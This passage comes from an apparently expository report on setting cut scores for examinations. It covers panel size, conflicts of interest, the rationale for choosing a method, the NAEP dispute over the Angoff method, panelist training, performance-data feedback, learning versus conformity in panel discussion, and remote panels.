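With a correlation of 0.2, going from eight panelists to 32 barely reduces the standard error, and no panel of any size could bring it below 0.68. Organisers can't estimate the correlation from one meeting, because an influence that shifts all the panelists together doesn't change the differences between them. They need a second panel that meets separately, as Pitoniak's matched panels of accountants did. With 32 qualified people, two panels of 16 would usually be more informative than one large panel.

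### What studies say about minimum size

Recommended panel sizes vary. Morgan suggests at least ten panelists, to include the necessary range of people, and no more than about 25, so that everyone can take part in the discussion. Kim and colleagues found minimums as low as four to six in the literature, and recommendations of up to 20. *Determining whether Community Health Workers are 'Deployment Ready' Using Standard Setting* (Taylor, Nhlema and colleagues, 2018) cites research suggesting that six panelists are enough for a reliable result if they discuss their ratings, and ten if they do not. The figure of six needs caution, since some of the extra consistency after discussion may come from panelists copying one another.

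Meeting such a minimum does not guarantee that panellists will agree, as Taylor and colleagues found with their own panel. In Malawi, 12 panellists independently rated the importance and difficulty of 20 questions for trainee community health workers. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.064 for importance and 0.074 for difficulty. Taylor and colleagues recommended more time for training and discussion in future.

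Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Equal Z standard-setting method to estimate the minimum number of panelists*, tested the effect of panel size. They used judgments from 31 senior clinicians at a Taipei hospital on a practical examination with 12 stations, each testing a different clinical task. For every station, each clinician had named the lowest score that certainly showed competence and the highest score that certainly showed incompetence. The equal Z method places the cut score between the averages of these two scores, nearer to the one on which panelists agree more closely. Yang and colleagues then used a computer to draw 1,000 random panels of five to 25 from the 31 clinicians.

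Panels of 10 or more reached 90 percent confidence, and panels of 15 or more reached 95 percent. The average cut score did not differ significantly between panel sizes at any station. At the first station, for example, it stayed between 10.86 and 11.10 for every size from 5 to 25.

These results are less reassuring than they sound. The confidence figure indicates whether the cut score falls clearly between certain failure and certain competence, not how closely another panel would agree. It rises automatically with panel size because the standard errors shrink. It also rises when panelists leave a wider gap between their two scores, so a panel with a vaguer idea of the borderline could appear more confident. The stable averages are unsurprising, since random panels drawn from the same 31 people should average about the same at any size. A hospital has only one panel, and a small panel's cut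 score can still be far from that average.

The mix of people on a panel may matter as much as their number. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier simulation of the Angoff method in which panels with more diverse expertise set more precise cut scores, while agreement among panelists explained only 5.1 percent of the variation in precision. The researchers could measure precision because a simulation can include a true cut score, which a real examination does not have. The result is therefore better evidence for recruiting varied panels than for any particular mix.

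Based on these studies, 10 to 15 panelists is a reasonable starting point for many examinations, but reaching that number does not make a result trustworthy. Cizek's advice to use as many participants as is practical is sensible if the extra people are qualified and the facilitator can still involve everyone.

### Conflicts of interest

The people who know most about a test often have something to gain from its cut score. Pitoniak notes that results on US state tests can determine whether teachers receive bonuses or the state takes over a school. Teachers on such a panel might prefer a low cut score, while established members of a profession might prefer a high one that limits competition. Jaeger's "legitimate interest" is a reason to give people a voice, yet the same interest can be a reason to doubt their judgment. (The problem will recur with AI capability triggers, since many of the best-informed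 judges work for AI developers.)

In the Malawi study, nine of the 12 panelists worked for Partners In Health, the organisation introducing the new health worker programme. The other three worked for its partner, the Ministry of Health. The panel met during an orientation event for the people who would deliver the training. A high failure rate could have left the programme short of workers and made the training look poor, while a low pass mark could have put patients at risk.

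The programme lowered the pass mark by one standard error of measurement, to 53.3 percent, after the group discussed the consequences of failing and worried that capable workers might fail because they were unused to written tests. Workers who passed only because of the reduction were to receive closer supervision. The people weighing the risk of failing capable workers against the risk of passing incapable ones came from the organisations running the programme. An outside member, or separate approval of the reduction, would have made the decision easier to defend, although the reasons for it were good and nothing suggests that self-interest drove it.

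Pitoniak's study had a milder version of the problem. The AICPA, which runs the accountancy examination, funded the research, found the participants and hosted the meetings, and three of the 16 panelists worked for it. No candidate's licence depended on the result, so the potential harm was small. Organisers setting an operational cut score would need to explain why the examination's owner should have seats on the panel.

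Morgan's main safeguard is separating the roles. The facilitator should have no direct stake in the outcome and should not be any panelist's boss, because people may hesitate to contradict someone who can affect their careers. By the same reasoning, organisers should avoid putting a manager and their staff on one panel. Members of the adopting body should stay out of the session for a similar reason. Morgan adds that a facilitator who knows the subject may find it harder to stay impartial.

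Excluding everyone with an interest in the outcome could leave nobody qualified. Organisers can instead ask panelists to declare their interests before the meeting, exclude those who would gain directly, and limit the seats for any one employer. They can also recalculate the cut score without the panelists who declared an interest. If the two people who chose 35 in Pitoniak's display had declared an interest, removing them would lower the average from 33 to 32.3, which would still round up to a cut score of 33. Recalculating cannot remove any influence these panelists had on the others during discussion, so it works best with ratings made before the panel talked.

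Recruiting more people from the same source will not remove a shared bias. Suppose all eligible accountants would average 33, but those willing to volunteer would average 34. Eight volunteers with the spread in Pitoniak's display would typically average about 34, give or take 1.1 points (two standard errors), a range that includes 33. Thirty-two volunteers would also average about 34, but with a range of only 33.5 to 34.5. The larger panel would be just as far off on average, and its range would wrongly exclude 33. Drawing names at random from the register of eligible accountants, and paying them for their time so that more accept, would do more to correct the result than adding 24 volunteers.

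## Choosing the method and giving reasons for the choice

The 2014 *Standards* require testing programmes to document the rationale for a cut score but do not list what the rationale must contain. An agency could write that it used the Angoff method because other agencies use it, but that reason would apply to almost any examination. A useful rationale explains why the method suits the particular decision, test and panel.

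### What a rationale should contain

Organisers should start by identifying the decision the cut score will be used to make. In *A System of Performance Standards*, D'Brot imagines a state that wants its test to show who is ready for college and also to decide who graduates from high school. If 40 percent of students reach the college-ready level, a single cut score would stop the other 60 percent from graduating. No method for setting the cut score can fix this, but organisers who write down both purposes are more likely to notice that they need two cut scores.

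The format of the test limits the choice of method. In *The standard setting process*, Kampa, Wagner and Köller set cut scores on a science test that 3,641 German students took in their last year of school. For ordinary multiple-choice items, nine experts judged whether a minimally competent student would answer correctly. For complex items worth several points, they estimated how many points such a student would earn.

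Kampa and colleagues justified these variants of the Angoff method partly by their fit with the two formats and partly by earlier studies in which judges found it easier to answer yes or no than to give a percentage. They acknowledged that yes/no answers discard information and can push cut scores towards the extremes. Panelist B in the earlier five-item example gave every item a probability of at least 0.55. If asked for yes or no answers, B would presumably say yes to all five items and expect a borderline examinee to get a perfect score instead of 3.70.

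The rationale should also compare the judgments the method requires with what panelists know from experience. An accountant who supervises new staff has watched them work but may never have seen how candidates perform on individual examination questions. A method that requires estimates of item difficulty relies on knowledge this accountant may lack, unless the organisers supply it.

Organisers should also state the rule for combining ratings, including whether to use the mean or the median, which round counts, and how to round a fractional result. They should name the alternatives they considered and say why they rejected them. Cost is an acceptable reason. Pitoniak, for example, studied two quicker methods partly because professional panelists are expensive and hard to recruit.

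Organisers should write down and date their choice of method and their reasons for it before they see any ratings or pass rates, so that nobody can choose a method for its convenient result. They should also record in advance the criteria a result must meet. Kampa and colleagues stated that their ratings would count as reliable if a standard coefficient exceeded 0.60 and rose between rounds. They also considered two intended uses separately, and concluded that the cut scores could show students' strengths and weaknesses in science but not their readiness to study it at university.

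### What each method asks of panelists

The four methods below differ mainly in what panelists look at.

| Method | What panelists look at | What they judge | How the judgments become a cut score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angoff | One item at a time | The probability that a borderline examinee would answer correctly | Add up each panelist's estimates and average the sums |
| Bookmark | All the items, ordered from easiest to hardest | Where a borderline examinee's chance of success falls below a set level, usually two-thirds | Convert each bookmark to a level of ability, average the levels and convert the average to a test score |
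| Body of Work | Complete sets of examinees' answers, with the scores hidden | Which performance category each set belongs in | Fit a curve to find the score at which panelists are as likely to choose the higher category as the lower |
| Contrasting groups | Examinees they know | Whether each person is clearly above or clearly below the standard | Compare the two groups' test scores and choose the score that best separates them |

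With the Bookmark method, which Lewis, Mitzel and Green introduced in 1996, panelists do not have to give a number for every item. They still have to imagine a borderline examinee and understand clearly what a two-thirds chance means. The method works with written answers as well as multiple-choice items. A written question worth three points appears in the booklet three times, once for each score point, with a sample answer that earned that score.

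Body of Work suits essays and mixed tests because panelists judge whole performances, much as teachers do when they mark, but it gives the organisers more work. According to Cizek and colleagues, facilitators may go through as many as 1,000 scored samples to select 40 or 50 that cover the range. After a first round of sorting, they drop samples far from any likely cut score and add more near the boundaries. Their selection affects what the panel can recommend. In one example, which used a 50-point language test, the facilitators had removed all work that scored below 13 before the panel met. The rationale should therefore record who chose the samples and by what rule.

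The contrasting-groups method requires the most familiar kind of judgment, since teachers and supervisors assess people all the time. But a teacher may rate a hard-working student too generously, and the test scores cannot be used to correct that classification because they are being compared with it. The method is also of little use to a national licensing board whose panelists have never met the candidates.

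Suppose a board licenses pharmacists with 120 multiple-choice questions, and its panelists supervise trainees but have not met most candidates. The board might choose the Angoff method because each question has a single right answer, and promise to show panelists data on past candidates' performance because supervisors rarely see it. It might reject contrasting groups because the panel could classify only a few candidates, and Body of Work because multiple-choice answer sheets reveal little about how a candidate thinks. It would commit to using the median of the second-round ratings, rounded up, as the cut score. Each of these reasons is specific enough for a critic to dispute, unlike "because other agencies use it".

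### How the two-thirds criterion moves a result

A Bookmark panel needs a definition of "likely to succeed", and organisers usually choose a probability of 0.67. An example from Cizek and colleagues contains enough data to show the effect of choosing 0.50 instead. In it, twelve panelists placed bookmarks in a 50-page booklet for a British reading test to mark the lowest level of achievement.

For a multiple-choice item, the ability an examinee needs for a 0.67 chance of success is *b* + 0.708/(1.7*a*), where *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* describes how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The 0.708 is the natural logarithm of 0.67/0.33. For a 0.50 chance, the odds are even, so the logarithm is zero and the ability needed is *b*.

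| Bookmarked page | Panelists | Ability needed at 0.67 | Ability needed at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −2.352 | −2.770 |
| 5 | 3 | −1.492 | −2.282 |
| 6 | 7 | −1.517 | −2.203 |
| **Average of all 12** | | **−1.650** | **−2.317** |

(Cizek and colleagues print an average of −1.594 for the 0.67 column, which does not match the placements they list.)

Under the test's scoring model, an examinee with an ability of −1.650 has an expected score of about 15 out of 50, and one with an ability of −2.317 has an expected score of about 10. Changing the criterion while keeping the bookmarks in the same places therefore lowers the cut score by nearly five points.

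Panelists who fully understood the criterion would move their bookmarks to about page 10, because a borderline examinee has an even chance on harder items than those on which the chance is two-thirds. The cut score would then stay roughly where it was. The choice of criterion matters to the extent that panelists fail to make this adjustment. In 2004, Cizek and colleagues still listed whether panelists use one probability better than another as a question for research.

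Huynh found that 0.67 gets the most information from the test under one common scoring model, while Wang preferred 0.50 under a simpler one. Neither technical argument shows that panelists can tell a two-thirds chance from an even one. The organisers should therefore state the value and the reason for it in their rationale, and they could test the panel's understanding by asking some panelists to use the other value.

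In the example, the seven panelists who placed their bookmarks on page 6 set a slightly lower standard than the three who chose page 5, although a later bookmark should normally set a higher one. A reviewer could catch this. It happens because the booklet orders items by their difficulty at a response probability of 0.50, but the cut score uses 0.67, and the two orders differ.

### Whether panelists can estimate difficulty

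The Angoff method assumes that panelists can estimate how a borderline examinee will do on each item. Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, tested this under favourable conditions. They asked 26 sixth-grade teachers to estimate how their own students, 724 in all, would do on a 50-item science test used throughout the school district. The teachers made one set of estimates for all their students and another for the borderline students, and the researchers compared both with the actual results.

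The teachers' estimates were more accurate for the whole group than for the borderline students, but were not highly accurate for either. Impara and Plake concluded that using the Angoff procedure to estimate proportions correct "may be questionable". Most panels work under worse conditions because their members do not know the examinees. But the teachers worked without the discussion and performance data that many panels receive, so the study is better evidence about unaided estimates than about estimates from the final round of a full meeting.

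Panelists seem better at ranking items than at estimating probabilities. In *Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut-scores on two tests*, Bramley (2020) took 0.6 as a typical correlation between experts' estimates and actual difficulty, where 1 is a perfect match. He then simulated judges carrying an existing cut score over to a new 60-point test, a task that has a correct answer. At a correlation of 0.6, the result was within one point of the correct score only about half the time, and was off by three points or more about a quarter of the time. At 0.9, which is much higher than usual, it was within one point 75 to 80 percent of the time.

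Even these figures are probably optimistic. The simulation assumed that the judges' estimates were right on average and had the right spread, but real judges tend to overestimate the difficulty of easy items and underestimate that of hard ones. In the extreme case, a panel hardly distinguishes between items. *Standard setting in Australian medical schools* compares nine schools that rated the same questions, one of which gave 39 items a 50 percent chance of a correct answer, regardless of their difficulty. The schools' cut scores ranged from 50 to 60 percent.

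*AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* reports that the estimates of ten faculty judges correlated with observed item difficulty at 0.437, and those of five language models at 0.552. The two panels' cut scores still led to identical pass and fail decisions, so agreement on who passes is weak evidence that either panel judged individual items well.

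In 1997, Impara and Plake proposed an easier task than the usual Angoff method. Panelists thought of one real borderline student and answered yes or no for each item. The cut score was similar to the Angoff one, and panelists disagreed less. Chinn and Hertz later found more disagreement with yes/no ratings, although they had changed the instructions and the way they selected panelists. An easier task may make panelists more confident without making them more accurate, so organisers who choose it still need to compare the ratings with real results.

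### The dispute over the National Assessment

The longest argument about whether panelists can do what the Angoff method requires concerns NAEP, the US programme of school tests. The National Assessment Governing Board, which sets policy for NAEP, began work in 1990 on cut scores for the basic, proficient and advanced levels. Panelists had to estimate, for each multiple-choice item, the probability that a student on the border of each level would answer correctly. Several reviews criticised the results, and the National Academy of Education's reviews called the task nearly impossible.

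A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the process again at the request of Congress. Its report, *Setting Reasonable and Useful Performance Standards* (1999), repeated the verdict "fundamentally flawed" and gave three reasons. Too few students reached the advanced level for the results to be believable. Panels set higher cut scores with written-answer items than with multiple-choice items. Research, including Impara and Plake's, suggested that panelists could not estimate the probabilities accurately. Small errors in the same direction add up, so overestimating by 0.03 on each of 100 one-point items raises the cut score by three points.

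The first reason is the weakest. The committee accepted that no true achievement levels exist, so it needed an outside comparison to call the results unbelievable. It relied partly on how many students do well in advanced placement courses (college-level courses taken in high school), but elsewhere in the same chapter it warned readers not to equate NAEP's advanced level with success in those courses. The second reason is harder to answer because it does not depend on a view of how many students should be advanced. If panelists apply the same standard throughout, the type of item should make little difference.

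The third reason has good support, but it may not explain why the cut scores were so high. The committee suspected that panelists round high probabilities up, for example from 0.95 to 1.00. The studies Bramley cites found the opposite tendency, which would lower an advanced cut score, since advanced students find most items easy.

The board's handling of the 1996 science assessment made the process harder to defend. The grade 8 panelists said they were not confident that they shared an understanding of the levels. They met again and lowered their cut scores, but the results still looked implausible, and a committee of the board recommended changing seven of the nine cut scores across all grades. The changes moved as many as 40 of the roughly 190 items in a grade's pool to a different level. The board was entitled to overrule its panels, and said it did so because some recommendations were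 not reasonable. It did not explain how it judged reasonableness or decided the size of each change, so nobody else could repeat the process. A new group of educators then wrote descriptions to fit the adjusted cut scores, setting out what students at each level could do rather than what they should be able to do, as the original descriptions had.

In a report ordered by Congress, the board called the Angoff method "state of the art" because other test developers used it, and described its procedures as the best available, according to Education Week's *NAGB Will Keep Achievement Levels-For Time Being* (1999). In 2000, Ronald Hambleton and colleagues defended the board's process in *Educational Measurement: Issues and Practice*, responding directly to the council's chapter. Other specialists, including Kane, had answered the earlier reviews. Kampa and colleagues later wrote that experts had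 "refuted" the criticism of the judgment task.

That goes too far, given what Impara and Plake found. Wide use does not show that panelists can do the task. The argument that nothing better was available is stronger, and the National Research Council largely conceded it, writing that "no clearly proven alternatives exist". The Council suggested looking into the contrasting groups and Bookmark methods.

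Later work on NAEP indicates that changing the method would not have settled the matter. Wyse (2009), in *A Comprehensive Item Response Theory Framework for Evaluating Standard Setting*, examined a 2005 mathematics study that used both an Angoff variant and Mapmark, a version of Bookmark, and found possible bias with both. For whole panels, the bias mostly had little effect on how many students passed. The exceptions were the basic cut score with the Angoff variant and the basic and proficient cut scores with Mapmark.

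Congress had allowed for such doubts in the 1994 law, which kept the levels developmental until the commissioner of the National Center for Education Statistics, which runs NAEP, found them "reasonable, valid, and informative to the public" after an official evaluation. *Alternative Approaches to Setting Performance Standards* recounts that the 2009 science assessment, some two decades after the first levels, again produced results that critics called unreasonable. The levels were still developmental at that time.

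Another evaluation followed in November 2016. The National Assessment Governing Board's *Discussion of Proposed Revised Policy Statement on NAEP Achievement Level Setting* (2018) describes how the board responded by revising its 1995 policy and committing to regular reviews of the levels. Only a finding by the commissioner, not a revised policy, can end the levels' trial status, and no commissioner appears to have made such a finding.

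## Training the panel and giving it feedback

The teachers in Impara and Plake's study estimated item difficulty without discussion or performance data. Most panels get both, as well as training. Katz (2019), in *Standard Setting Panelist Cognition*, calls the panelists' individual judgments the "kernel" of a study, a term borrowed from Paul Brandon. The other activities support these judgments by helping panelists use what they know about the subject and the examinees. But the activities can also push a panel towards a particular result, so organisers need evidence of each one's effect.

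### Before the first rating

Training usually starts with an orientation to the purpose of the cut score. A good orientation prevents panelists from working on the wrong problem, as some of Pitoniak's accountants did when they thought the examination had an official standard of 75 percent. To check that it worked, organisers can ask each panelist to write down what decision the cut score will be used for and what will happen to people who score below it.

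An orientation can also influence the cut score. Robert Linn suggested in 1994 that standard setting can serve four purposes: exhortation (urging schools and students to do better), exemplification (giving educators concrete examples of the skills in the curriculum), accountability for educators, and certification of what students have achieved. Cizek and colleagues describe how the orientation might differ depending on the purpose. If a state wants "world-class" expectations, a person of high status might open the meeting by describing how easy the old examinations were and how employers' needs are changing. This encourages panelists to set a high cut score. An orientation for exemplification would instead spend the time on examples of the skills.

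Panelists need to know the purpose of the cut scores, because it narrows the range of reasonable choices. But if they hear a speech about low standards, they also learn that they are expected to set higher cut scores. An authority that wants a demanding standard can describe that standard in the performance level descriptions, where critics can read it.

Panelists may have other purposes in mind when they set cut scores. Ferdous and Plake (2005) grouped panelists by whether they had set low, medium or high cut scores, and held focus groups with them. All said they had paid attention to the performance level descriptions. According to Katz, the panelists with the lowest cut scores also said they had considered the testing requirements of the No Child Left Behind Act, a US law that held schools accountable for test results, while those with higher cut scores had not. The panelists with the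 lowest cut scores may have wanted to protect schools from high failure rates, though people do not always know why they chose a number.

Next, panelists take the test, ideally under exam conditions, and mark their own answers, because experts who see a question with the correct answer beside it can easily underestimate its difficulty. The marked answer sheets document this step. There is some evidence that taking the test affects ratings. Margolis, Clauser and colleagues (2015) had judges answer 45 items before rating them, and the judges gave significantly lower ratings to the items they had got wrong. These lower ratings may be partly justified, since items that experts miss are probably hard for candidates too. But a specialist who has forgotten a topic may underestimate how well recent graduates know it.

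The discussion after the test can turn into complaints about bad questions. Katz would have panelists discuss what makes some items harder than others, because they will need that analysis when they start rating.

Panelists then study the performance level descriptions so that they share an understanding of terms like "proficient". Much of the meaning depends on small qualifying words. In NAEP's grade 4 reading descriptions, for example, pupils at the basic level make "simple inferences" and "relatively obvious connections" to their own experience. Vague descriptions leave room for disagreement, but Cizek and colleagues point out that when descriptions are very detailed, many pupils will lack some skill listed for their category, because pupils are usually sorted by total score. One way to check panelists' understanding is to give them a few unlabelled samples of work and see whether they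 independently assign each sample to the same level.

The panel next agrees on what a borderline examinee is like, so that nobody rates the items for a typical proficient pupil instead. *Effects of Item-Level Feedback on the Ratings Provided by Judges* (Peabody, 2014) describes a panel of doctors preparing to set a cut score for a specialist certification examination. The trainers asked each doctor to think of a colleague who knew too little to be certified, and then of one who was barely qualified.

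*The influence of performance data on awarders estimates in Angoff awarding meetings* (Novaković, 2008) reports that the chair described the borderline candidate as someone who would pass on a good day and fail on a bad one. The chair also suggested thinking of former students. Novaković notes that this makes the task easier but may make the ratings vary more, presumably because each panelist remembers different students.

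The group therefore needs a shared written definition too. Katz recommends including the level of each skill, so that a definition for a French test would refer to "common" idioms and not just idioms. Panelists may also give too little weight to skills that the definition only implies. In Hurtz and Auerbach's 2003 meta-analysis of changes to the Angoff method, judges who used a common definition of the borderline examinee tended to agree more closely. Organisers can check for a shared understanding by asking panelists to describe the borderline examinee in their own words.

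Practice ratings reveal misunderstandings of the rating task. Peabody's doctors were supposed to rate items from 0 to 100. Their online training lasted 30 to 45 minutes and included screenshots of the rating software, but Peabody's account mentions no practice ratings. Of the 49 doctors who submitted ratings, six used a ten-point scale for at least one item. The organisers excluded one doctor who had used it for every item and multiplied the others' single-digit ratings by ten. A doctor who typed 7 probably meant 70, but on a very hard item 7 could be the intended rating. If the doctors had rated a few practice items, the organisers could have asked them which they meant.

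The last step before the ratings count is a readiness check. Organisers often use a short questionnaire on whether the training was adequate, but panelists who have misunderstood the task may sincerely believe that they understand it. A demonstration is better evidence. The facilitator could ask panelists three questions:

- What does a rating of 60 mean for a group of 100 borderline examinees?
- Does the rating describe how those examinees would do or how they should do?
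- Is there a percentage that the final cut score ought to match?

The last question would probably have exposed the accountants' belief about 75 percent. The organisers should decide in advance how to handle a wrong answer. For example, they could retrain the panelist and, if that fails, let them observe without rating.

McGinty (2005) took notes during panelists' discussions and identified the difficulties they often mentioned. The panelists seemed particularly confused about which parts of the work were policy and how they should apply their expertise. How well a successful candidate should perform is a policy matter, while how well a borderline examinee would perform is a prediction. A panelist who confuses the two will probably set a higher cut score, because experts are reluctant to say that a competent person should get an important question wrong.

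Panelists may go on learning after they pass a readiness check. Skorupski and Hambleton (2005), in *What are panelists thinking when they participate in standard-setting studies?*, gave panelists questionnaires at several points in a study. According to Katz, the answers showed that panelists' understanding of the performance level descriptions and the process evolved, and that their confidence in their judgments changed. First-round ratings may therefore reflect an incomplete understanding, which supports holding a second round. Wyse's analysis of NAEP is consistent with this, since possible bias in the cut scores was more of a concern in the earlier rounds. But questionnaires cannot fully show how panelists arrive at a rating, because people can report only the thoughts they are aware of.

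### How members and facilitators can steer a discussion

After the first round, the facilitator usually shows panelists how their ratings compare and asks them to discuss the differences. A panelist who overlooked a tempting wrong answer can then correct the mistake. But panelists may also feel pressure to conform, a concern that Anne Fitzpatrick raised in 1984 and again in 1989. In groups of ten or more, four or five people typically do most of the talking, so the discussion may mainly reflect their views.

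The five-item example from the start shows how this could affect a cut score. The panelists' totals were 3.30, 3.70 and 2.60. Suppose panelist B, who had the highest total, is a respected senior colleague, and the other two move to 3.60 and 3.50 after hearing B's opinion. The average rises from 3.20 to 3.60, while the gap between the highest and lowest totals shrinks from 1.10 points to 0.20. An organiser who looked only at agreement would judge the discussion a success.

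Facilitators can steer a panel by choosing which items to discuss and whom to call on, or by making a panelist with an unusual rating feel obliged to defend it. A script for introducing the task and the figures helps limit this influence.

The chair in Novaković's study let panelists say whether they had rated an item high or low, but not give the exact number. This was meant to reduce the influence of the more vocal members. Panelists had made their first ratings alone at home. Organisers can compare these with the later ratings to check whether the group moved towards one person across most items. If it did, that person may have dominated the others or had the best arguments, so organisers also need some record of the reasons people gave.

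### What discussion and performance data change

In Hurtz and Auerbach's meta-analysis, cut scores tended to rise when panelists discussed their ratings and to fall when they saw normative data, such as figures on examinees' performance. Panels that used a common definition and later discussed their ratings tended to set the highest cut scores and agree most closely. Without a true cut score for comparison, a meta-analysis cannot show whether the panelists understood the standard better or pushed one another to be stricter.

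Margolis and Clauser (2014), in *The Impact of Examinee Performance Information on Judges' Cut Scores*, examined 18 panels for three medical licensing examinations. The cut score changed significantly in every panel after the judges saw performance data, and for most panels the change made a nontrivial difference to the failure rate. The judges also generally disagreed less. The study did not support the idea that data generally lower cut scores, so organisers can expect performance data to change the cut score, but not necessarily to lower it.

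Most panels receive data and discuss their ratings at the same meeting, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the data from that of the discussion. Novaković separated the two in a study of seven experts in teaching exercise and fitness. The experts rated two multiple-choice tests at home and then met twice on the same day. At the first meeting they only discussed the items. At the second they also saw what percentage of all candidates had answered each item correctly.

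| | Discussion only (27 items) | Discussion and performance data (28 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings changed, average per judge | 5.1 | 11.3 |
| Correlation with borderline candidates' actual results | 0.23, then 0.19 | 0.60, then 0.79 |
| Recommended pass mark | 21, then 21 | 20, then 19 |

Discussion alone did not help these judges tell hard items from easy ones. They ranked the items more accurately with the data, although the pass mark changed by only one point. The study was small and had a design weakness, because the judges saw the data only at the second meeting and were already better at predicting results on that test before they saw any.

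Studies at the US National Board of Medical Examiners found much the same pattern. As Peabody recounts, Clauser, Swanson and Harik reported in 2002 that discussion brought judges' ratings closer together within each of three groups, but that the ratings did not correlate any better with actual item difficulty until the judges received performance data. A 2009 study by Clauser, Harik and others found the same.

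Different kinds of data also lead a panel towards different cut scores. For example, if panelists simply copied the percentage of all candidates who answered each item correctly, their cut score would be the candidates' average score, which was 16 out of 28 on the second of Novaković's tests.

Peabody's doctors were supposed to see conditional *p*-values, which estimate how candidates exactly at the current passing standard would do. Under the scoring model for that examination, the probability of a correct answer is

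*P* = *e*^(θ − *b*) / (1 + *e*^(θ − *b*)),

where θ is the ability level at the current passing standard, *b* is the item's difficulty and *e* is about 2.718. If the ability level is one unit above the item's difficulty, *P* is about 0.73. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected score of someone at the current standard. A panel that copied them all would therefore reproduce the existing cut score, whether or not it was a good one.

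A third format ranks the candidates by score, divides them into tenths and shows the results for each tenth. Panelists then have to decide which tenth the borderline examinee belongs to, so it is harder for them to copy the figures. The facilitator should explain which group each figure describes.

Panelists can also receive feedback on how consistent their own ratings are, which might show, for instance, that they rated a hard item as easier than an easy one. *The effects of intrajudge consistency feedback in an Angoff standard-setting procedure* (2013) notes that specialists have routinely suggested such feedback but researchers have done little to test it experimentally.

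Impact data show how many people would pass at a proposed cut score. They can help a panel notice that it has badly misjudged the test, but they can also lead panelists to work backwards from a pass rate they are used to, as the Korean medical panel may have done. Organisers can limit this problem by collecting final item ratings before showing impact data. They can then ask whether the panel wants to change its recommendation and why, and send the original and any revised cut score to the adopting body.

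### When the performance data are wrong

In *Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data in an Angoff Standard-Setting Exercise*, Clauser, Mee and Baldwin (2009) tested how critically judges used performance data when setting standards for a medical licensing examination. After their first ratings, the judges saw how candidates at different score levels had done on each item and how many had chosen each wrong answer.

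The researchers had altered some of these figures. In the first of two studies, they randomly raised or lowered the conditional *p*-values of about half the items by 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 standard deviations. Peabody describes the resulting changes as relatively small. In the second study, they paired half the items with the complete results of a different item, so a judge might see a hard question with the results of an easy one. In both studies, the judges substantially changed their ratings whether or not the data were accurate.

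Mee, Clauser and Margolis (2013), in *The Impact of Process Instructions on Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data*, repeated the test but warned three panels that some of the data were wrong. They didn't say which items were affected, and asked the judges to use only the figures they believed. The judges relied less on the data than earlier panels had, but the accuracy of the data still made little apparent difference to how much they changed their ratings.

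These results show that judges cannot be relied on to catch errors in the data, so organisers need to verify the figures before the meeting. They do not show that the judges were careless, since a judge can reasonably trust official statistics over a guess. The results also weaken a common kind of evidence, namely that ratings match performance data more closely after judges see the data. The closer match may show only that the judges used the data. First-round ratings are much better evidence of what judges know about the examinees.

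Random errors like those in the first study would partly cancel out in the final cut score, because some raise ratings and others lower them. Errors that all raise or all lower ratings are a bigger problem. For example, Novaković's candidates took the tests as part of a research study. If they tried less hard than they would in a real examination, every item would look too hard, and judges who followed the data would set the pass mark too low.

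Peabody studied a much larger, accidental error. A mistake in a formula inverted the figures shown to 46 doctors rating 120 items. For an item that 90 percent of borderline candidates should have answered correctly, the doctors saw 10 percent. Peabody concluded that most of them had ignored the feedback almost entirely, and suggested that judges trust themselves when the discrepancy is large enough.

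The results only partly support this. For 36 of the 46 doctors, the correlation between their ratings and the false figures rose by at least 0.1, and six ended with correlations of 0.65 or higher. The average rating did not change significantly, but inverted figures would push the ratings of easy items down and those of hard items up, so the changes could cancel out. The doctors changed their ratings more on items they had answered wrongly, by an average of 6.7 points compared with 5.5 on the others. They may have been more willing to follow the data when they doubted their own knowledge.

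### Whether panels converge by learning or by conforming

According to Peabody, specialists such as Hambleton and Pitoniak have generally considered it a benefit when panelists' judgments converge after discussion. These specialists could argue that panelists agree more because they have learned from one another.

Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, complained that most researchers had treated different kinds of group influence as one. Kaplan and Miller (1987), in *Group Decision Making and Normative Versus Informational Influence*, explain that informational influence works through facts and persuasive arguments, as when a panelist lowers a rating because a colleague has pointed out a misleading phrase. Normative influence comes from the wish to meet other people's expectations, as when a panelist lowers a rating to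 avoid being the outlier.

There is some evidence that people learn from the group. *Effect of Group Performance on Subsequent Individual Performance* reports an experiment in which people first reached a group consensus on one set of judgments. They still used more similar strategies when they later worked alone on different but related judgments. If they had only been going along with the group, we would expect much of the similarity to disappear once they were alone.

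But judges can make the same mistake. Clauser, Mee and Margolis (2013) randomly assigned judges to two groups that would receive different amounts of data. Before they saw any data, the two groups' ratings resembled each other more than they resembled the items' actual difficulty. The judges seemed to share partly wrong ideas about difficulty. Discussion could easily strengthen such ideas, which may help explain why agreement can rise without any improvement in accuracy.

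Defenders of discussion could fairly answer that item difficulty is the wrong test. A panel also has to agree on what the performance standard means, and no statistic can show whether it has interpreted the words correctly. If a panellist realises during the meeting that they have been picturing an average candidate and lowers their ratings, the ratings have improved, even if they rank the items no better than before.

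Closer agreement is therefore modest evidence that panelists share an interpretation, but not that another panel would share it. Clauser and his co-authors found a substantial group effect in the 2002 study, and Peabody suggests that the differences may have begun when each group discussed the borderline examinee during training. Using two panels can reveal such effects if each trains separately. Panels that move closer together during discussion are probably responding to arguments that would persuade most qualified people. If they settle on different cut scores instead, the discussion has mainly produced agreement within each panel.

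### Remote panels

Remote panels save travel and make it easier to include people from many places. In Lee, Abou Chaar and colleagues (2024), *PRO-Angoff method for remote standard setting*, 15 doctors and other senior clinicians met by video to set cut scores for a questionnaire about patients' symptoms after surgery on the upper digestive system. For each symptom, two cut scores separated good, moderate and poor control.

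The organisers emailed training materials before each session and reviewed the main ideas at the start. Panelists entered their ratings in a web survey, saw a live summary on a shared screen, discussed it and could then revise their ratings. The panelists said they were confident in the process, but the study had no in-person panel for comparison, so it cannot show whether meeting by video changed the cut scores.

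Partway through, the organisers tested the interim cut scores on real cases. Panelists read a patient's answers and chose a category before seeing the one the cut scores would assign. One patient had trouble swallowing only once a month, with no effect on daily life. The panelists considered this good control, but the interim cut scores put the patient in the moderate category.

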